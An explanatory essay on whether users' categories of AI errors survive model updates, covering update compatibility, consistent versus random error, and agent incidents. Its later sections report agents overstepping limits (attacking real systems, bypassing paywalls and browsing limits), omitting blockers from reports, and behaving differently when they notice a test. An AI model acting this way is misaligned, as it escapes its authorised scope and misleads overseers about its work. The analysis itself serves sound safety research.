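To see how compatible updates are in practice, researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 past cases and then on 5,000. The second version always ranked cases by risk better than the first, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Developers seldom start from as few as 200 cases, so ordinary updates may score higher.

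Developers can train for compatibility directly. Training usually penalises a model for each error, and Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. A moderate extra penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a large one could make the new model noticeably less accurate. They tested this on small prediction models, not on chatbots.

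### Which categories last?

A subject label, such as "statistics", might stop being useful first, because a developer can improve a model at statistics by training it more on that subject. A category based on a cause of error might last longer, since developers tend to build and train successive models in similar ways. A very broad category might last longest.

The evidence fits the first guess fairly well. In school mathematics, Stringham and colleagues found five error categories for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4o, so a user who switched to GPT-4o would have had at least four outdated warnings. The gap between Gemini's scores in mathematics and visual puzzles also narrowed from one version to the next. An outdated warning may still point to a relatively weak area, though.

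When Potts and Sudhof replayed old chats with newer models, the most common types of failure stayed the same. These types last because they are broad. For example, "a plausible answer to a different question" describes both a failure of ChatGPT and the strange replies of Dewey, the parenting chatbot that only looks up stored answers. A description that fits such different systems will probably fit newer ones too, but it gives users little help in predicting which questions a system will get wrong.

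Categories that name causes have a more mixed record. McCoy and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1 still had trouble with rare tasks and unlikely answers, but less than earlier models did. DeepSeek's reasoning model avoided its predecessor's letter-counting mistake even though both process text in chunks, so a cause can remain after the errors it used to produce have stopped.

A category may also carry over from one company's model to another's. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable. If so, a user who switches to another company's similarly capable model may not have to relearn which errors to expect. That similarity would also make the second model less useful for checking the first one's answers.

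Users can test their categories after an update by saving some questions of each kind, with known answers, and asking them again. Suppose a model used to get half the questions in a category wrong, and the new version gets all 20 of the saved ones right. The category has clearly weakened, but it may not have disappeared, because a model that errs 14% of the time would still get all 20 right about once in 20 attempts. The questions also need to be private, or the new version may have been trained on them.

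### Are errors becoming more random?

A category can also become less useful because a model's errors depend more on chance. Hägele and colleagues examined this possibility in *The Hot Mess of AI* with their split between consistent and varying error, which they call *bias* and *variance*:

error = bias² + variance

The split is easiest to see for answers that are simply right or wrong. If a model gets a question right with probability *p*, its error rate is 1 − *p*, which equals (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the consistent part and the second is the varying part. Two imaginary models can then have the same error rate for very different reasons:

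| | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Consistent part | Varying part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always wrong on the same 20 questions | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong on every question one time in five | 20 | 4 | 16 |

With the first model, a perfect error category would pick out the 20 questions, and a user who checked only those would find every error. With the second, checking any 20 questions would find about four errors. More research into where the second model fails wouldn't help, because it is equally likely to be wrong on any question.

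The share of the error that varied between runs grew with longer reasoning and with the number of actions a model took. For software repairs, Hägele and colleagues compared runs that took more actions than usual with runs of the same task that took fewer. The longer runs scored about as well on average, but their errors varied much more. A long run is therefore only weak evidence that the attempt failed.

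The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the varying share stayed level or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, the consistent part of their error shrank much faster than the varying part.

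So the results suggest that the errors of better models may become easier to describe on easy tasks and harder to describe on difficult ones. They don't show that AI errors are becoming more random in general. The largest Qwen3 model in the study had only 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may be different in current models.

Averaging several attempts reduces the varying part of the error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the varying part fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the consistent part stayed the same. But this works only if the attempts can be repeated and their results averaged, which rules out actions such as sending an email.

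The rate of chance errors can still be predictable. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error at each step and never corrects itself. A job of 10 steps then goes wrong about 1% of the time, one of 100 steps about 10%, and one of 1,000 steps about 63%. The user can't predict which step will go wrong, but "jobs with very many steps" is a good error category and easy to apply.

### Systems that act over many steps

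An AI *agent* does a job through a series of actions, such as opening websites, editing files and filling in forms. It can make errors in these actions as well as in the final result. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published several reports on unwanted behaviour by their agents, and these contain some possible error categories.

One candidate category is discounting evidence that the surroundings are real. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. They were also running without the safeguards that come with released versions.

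In July, Anthropic had explained the first three incidents as misunderstandings, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. If that was right, clearer evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. To test this, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

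Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said. A person who predicts an agent's behaviour from its stated beliefs could make the same mistake.

Similar behaviour can have a different cause in another model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A category such as "attacks the wrong target" would cover both models, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which kind of warning each would respond to.

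Chance affected these incidents too. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the system as real, but when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another exercise, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who knew about this tendency could have expected trouble in about a fifth of the runs but could not have predicted which ones.

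The tendency also became weaker in newer models, but it did not disappear. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

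Most users will never run a security exercise, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Another candidate, working around a restriction instead of stopping, is closer to everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts cases into four groups. In one, Claude found a way to get data that required a fee or an access token. In another, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. The cases Anthropic had identified did little harm.

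"Works around restrictions" may be hard to apply consistently, because people often want an agent to get around a difficulty. Trying another website when one is down is sensible, but finding a way past a payment page is not. Two people could disagree about whether getting around a limit in a browsing tool fits the category, since the limit might be there for security or only to save money. It would be worth having several people label the same cases before anyone teaches this category, to see how much they agree.

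This tendency can also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A user who had learned to expect this error from the earlier model would have been wrong to expect it from the newer one, at least in situations like those in the test.

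The next update made a different error more common. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduce these omissions, so the same model may make different kinds of errors in different products.

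Bansal and colleagues warned about this kind of change. Someone who had come to rely on GPT-6 Astra's reports might continue to rely on reports from its successor. An omission is also hard to recognise from the report alone, because a report that doesn't mention a missing file can look the same as one from a job where every file was there.

Tests may understate how often agents behave in these ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a category could seem outdated in the developer's results but still describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

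In many of these cases, the agent couldn't do the job in the way it was supposed to. It then went outside its limits, or finished what it could and left the obstacle out of its report. The category "jobs where something is likely to block the agent" might therefore last longer than one that names a single response to being blocked, since an update can replace one response with another. It is also fairly easy for users to apply. For example, a person who asks an agent to compare prices from five suppliers may know that one of them shows its prices only to registered customers.

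That category is a guess from a small number of published cases, and the developers' figures describe what the models did, not whether people could foresee it. In a discussion of other agent failures, such as altering records or hiding a code change, Anthropic's alignment researchers say that concrete cases help developers and evaluators measure similar failures and build safeguards. A test with users would instead measure whether people who had learned about blocked jobs were better at choosing which of an agent's reports to check, such as the one that lists a price for the fifth supplier.
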